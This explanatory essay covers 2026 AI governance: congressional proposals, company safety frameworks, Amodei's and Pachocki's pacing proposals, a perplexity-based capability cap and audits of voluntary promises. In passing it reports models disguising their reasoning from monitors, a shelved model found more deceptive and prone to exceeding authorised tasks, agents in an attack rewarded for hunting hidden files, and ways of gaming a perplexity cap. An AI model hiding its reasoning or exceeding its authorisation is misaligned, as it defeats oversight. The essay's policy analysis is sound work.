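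Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. The figure doesn't measure how many would accept slower progress to get them. Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told the magazine that both parties seem to support safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and reports on companies' safety frameworks and incidents. Sanders is still calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, but has much less Republican support.

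The new Congress may also bargain over state laws. Democrats want binding federal standards and Cruz wants fewer state rules, so a compromise could exchange one for the other. A federal power to block unsafe models would be much stronger than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but if Congress replaced those laws with voluntary standards, companies would have fewer duties than they have now.

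## Limits that AI companies set on their own pace

AI companies can slow their own work without waiting for Congress. In autumn 2026, the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic both wrote that AI was advancing too fast, and both companies held something back. But a company can also lift a limit it set for itself, as Anthropic had done in February.

### Safety frameworks

The safety frameworks in the California and New York laws began as voluntary company policies that tie further development to safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company names dangerous abilities in advance, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, along with the safeguards it will need once a model has them, and then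 tests its models at intervals. Anthropic originally promised tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms.

Under its framework, a company is supposed to hold back a model that reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. For example, if a model reaches the threshold in March and the safeguards are not ready until June, the model is delayed by three months. Having the safeguards ready by February would avoid that delay, so a company that takes its framework seriously has a reason to start safety work early.

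At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep within their own limits. Competition soon weakened these promises. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This leakage argument has some merit. But a commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and competition was always the most likely reason it would. Anthropic's decision is a good reason to put less trust in any company's promise about what it will do under pressure.

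### Pachocki's case for voluntary slowdowns

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants shared standards to replace these separate frameworks, and hopes that companies will slow down by choice until then. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, argues that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.)

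His main worry is that models are getting harder to check. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This works best if training never rewards or punishes the reasoning, since the model then has no direct incentive to disguise it. But agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and stronger models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

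Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI had already called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Pachocki says that until such bars exist, OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed". He doesn't say what would make this necessary, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept this commitment.

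He also says the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Agents can already break into many computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best models to secure the important systems.

OpenAI meanwhile directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because Pachocki believes this is the only way for it to stay at the frontier. He stresses that he doesn't think the whole field should speed up. A company in the race described earlier can sincerely want everyone to slow down, but this doesn't reduce the pace if it keeps racing while the others do.

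### Amodei's three steps

Six days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. Consistent with this, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

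Amodei's other reason is the July attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents with greater capabilities but no worse intentions could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledges that the July attack did little economic harm.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

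- **Embedded evaluators:** outside assessors work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's.
- **Coordination among democracies:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- **Worldwide coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

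Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI after the July attack, whereas an evaluator who was there all year might have heard about the unauthorised message board in May.

Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison describes the evaluators' access well but their power less well. Bank supervisors work for the state and the bank can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

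Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further on 30 November and outlined legislation. Parekh (2026) summarises its five principles in *AI*, a newsletter article. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. It also couldn't train or deploy models above certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

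These rules would cover more than the laws now in force, which mostly apply to models on the market. The duty to assess internal use could have applied to OpenAI's July test, for example. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

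### How much a waiting period slows things down

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could also grow.

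A 14-day wait usually delays the next model by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the old model. The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In the first, building the next model takes 180 days with the new model's help, and the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one did. In the second, AI does nearly all the work, building the next model takes 10 days, and each model makes research ten times as fast as the last one did.

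| | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still do much of the work | 180 days | 187 days | 225 days |
| AI does nearly all the work | 10 days | 23 days | 91 days |

In the first case, the old model does seven days' worth of work during the 14-day wait, so the company loses only seven days. That lengthens the cycle by 4%, and the 90-day wait would lengthen it by 25%. In the second case, the 14-day wait more than doubles the time between models, and the 90-day wait makes it nine times as long. So Anthropic's rule would barely slow the present kind of research, but it would slow research much more if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

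This assumes that people can agree on which models count. A company could train a series of models, each too small an advance on the last to trigger the wait. The exemption for safety research may be harder to police. Pachocki points out that progress on alignment has usually been linked to general progress in AI. One of his examples is training models on human feedback, which was key to the early AI assistants. An engineer could do that kind of work on the first day of the wait and honestly call it safety research.

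### The perplexity cap

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) had suggested the measure for such limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

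Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose the text reads "The clinic moved my appointment to Wednesday", and the model has reached "my". It gives the next three words, as they come, probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64. With three words, the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4, which means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. In general,

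perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that actually came next. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they also call the loss. The two models here have a loss of 1.39 and 0.69.

Developers can measure this at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexity has fallen from 2.7 to about 2.2.

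Pachocki expects AI models to gain further transformative abilities when their loss reaches around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He hasn't said where that limit should be.

Unlike the computing threshold in the California and New York laws, a perplexity limit would account for more efficient training methods, which let a company build a stronger model with the same computing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many possible limits.

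A model's score at predicting text is less suitable for comparing AI with people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that even fairly small models of that time beat people at guessing the next piece of text. By this measure, AI overtook people years before anyone would have called it superintelligent. Developers would therefore have to decide separately which score is too far ahead of people, and they have little evidence to guide them, since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

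Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because their models split text into different tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If a model gives "Wednesday" a probability of 1/4 as one token, its perplexity on that token is 4. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would solve most of this problem.

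### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks.

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, but GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, so a cap based on loss would have stopped it first.

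Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5. A cap on pretraining set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in those years, including GPT-5. Agents became useful during the same period. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a cap would slow development more today.

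Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could make its score worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives any word with a Z a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

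Even when nobody cheats, the score can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose two models each choose between two words. The first always gives the right word a probability of 0.6, so it is right every time and has a perplexity of 1.67. The second gives the right word a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.05 in the tenth. It is right 90% of the time, but its confidence gives it a lower perplexity of 1.36.

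Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's account of the July attack fits this, since its agents had been rewarded during reinforcement learning for hunting for hidden files.

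Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap could slow progress. The scores of 19 models that anyone can download rose by 13.3 points a year on an index of capabilities, but by only 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The estimated speed under a cap ranges from 35% to 75% of the current speed, and the true effect might be smaller because companies would try harder to improve in other ways.

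Halving the pace would be a large effect for one rule. For this reason, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project support a cap, provided that a competent third party enforces it. They also favor limits on new training algorithms, to reduce the overhang (stored-up progress) that a cap would create.

Kaplan would track three more things alongside perplexity: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI and progress in monitoring it deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, so the two companies seem to disagree mainly about how much weight to give it.

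### What the companies have given up so far

None of these shared limits exists yet. The companies have taken some steps on their own, which differ a good deal in how much the companies give up and whether outsiders can confirm them.

| Step | What the company gives up | Who can check | What it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of one model from October | Anyone can see that it didn't appear, but only OpenAI has the full test results | Release |
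| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Evaluators, if they have access to the schedule | Capability |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Sales until its filters against misuse improve | Customers | Release |
| Anthropic moves staff to safety and security | The work of well over 100 technical staff on capability | Evaluators and the staff themselves | Capability |
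| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research | A few days per model | Evaluators with access to usage records | Capability |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | The evaluators | Neither directly |

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is good evidence that a safety test can stop a leading company from releasing a product. But OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only a month or two for a better model, and nothing suggests OpenAI's research slowed.

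Anthropic's delay comes earlier in the process. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company has put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Parekh writes that the company will use the time to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment, and that Amodei says no incident caused the delay. Amodei also says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month gap.

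The delay may slow Anthropic's progress by less than six weeks, because computers that aren't pretraining a new model can do more reinforcement learning on an existing one, much as OpenAI's researchers moved computing to other models in August. Kaplan, who works at Anthropic, makes the same objection to OpenAI's cap. Anthropic is also moving people out of its reinforcement learning team, which should limit the extra reinforcement learning, but it hasn't said that the total will fall.

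Outsiders also can't see what would have happened otherwise. AI projects often run late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips, and a company could describe such a delay as caution. An embedded evaluator could compare the announcement with the company's earlier plans. Anthropic's evaluators have started work, but Amodei calls the company's recent steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is mostly a promise until Anthropic trains its next frontier model.

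### Audits of earlier promises

The record of earlier voluntary promises is mixed. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and labelling AI content, and nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and 11 of them scored zero.

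A zero here means that a company had published no evidence that it had kept the promise. It may still have kept it, and companies have some reason to be quiet about security, but a promise that nobody can check gives outsiders little assurance. None of the eight commitments required a company to slow down. Promises about testing and labels are easier to keep than a promise to stop, so these scores probably overstate how well the companies would keep a promise to limit their pace.

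The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more recent and covers safety practices in general. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and graded five other companies lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for a slowdown, and the grades depend heavily on the graders' standards, but the ranking of companies is still informative.

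METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

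This finding is a strong argument for pacing, since models that are safe mainly because they are limited will become less safe as the company removes those limits. Access to unpublished evidence can also improve outside review. Anthropic let METR see examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

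### Critics who want more, and critics who want less

Some critics object to any self-policing by AI companies, because the company writes the rule, decides whether it has broken it, and loses money if it finds that it has. Anthropic's change of policy in February is their best example. GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample, though outsiders can't tell how many models OpenAI should have shelved but didn't.

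On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

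Amodei partly concedes the charge of racing. His strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that careful practices are possible and to pressure other companies into copying them by competing for staff and customers. He writes that this works best for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that the strategy starts two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even the best practices are still far from good enough. Neither can point to a measurement of which race has moved faster.

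Amodei's defence is that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build it first. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that it would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. The statement's signers and the AI Safety Index can both be right about Anthropic, since a company may be more careful than its rivals and still not be safe.

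Other critics see the essays as marketing. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and Parekh notes that they rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay. One morning's share price is weak evidence of motive, but Amodei says that many employees joined because of Anthropic's reputation for responsible practices, so the essays probably do have some commercial value. That doesn't make them insincere. A step is better evidence of sincerity if it costs the company more than it earns, and a long delay to training is more likely to do that than an essay.

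Critics on the other side think American companies are giving away their lead. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's first essay, and Washington called it a hoax, according to Parekh. Nvidia also has an interest here, since it sells the chips that fast development requires. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most. In the first case in the waiting-period table, a 90-day wait delays each new model by 45 days. After four models, the delays would total 180 days, enough to erase a six-month lead if Chinese labs kept their present pace and followed no similar rule.

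Amodei answers that the United States can also slow China down. He wants tighter chip export controls while the two governments talk about safety, and he praised the White House for agreeing to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Chinese labs also learn from American models, so slower American progress might slow them a little. If the export controls fail, though, the 60 to 90 days he proposes for the law would be much harder to defend than the 14 days Anthropic has chosen for itself.
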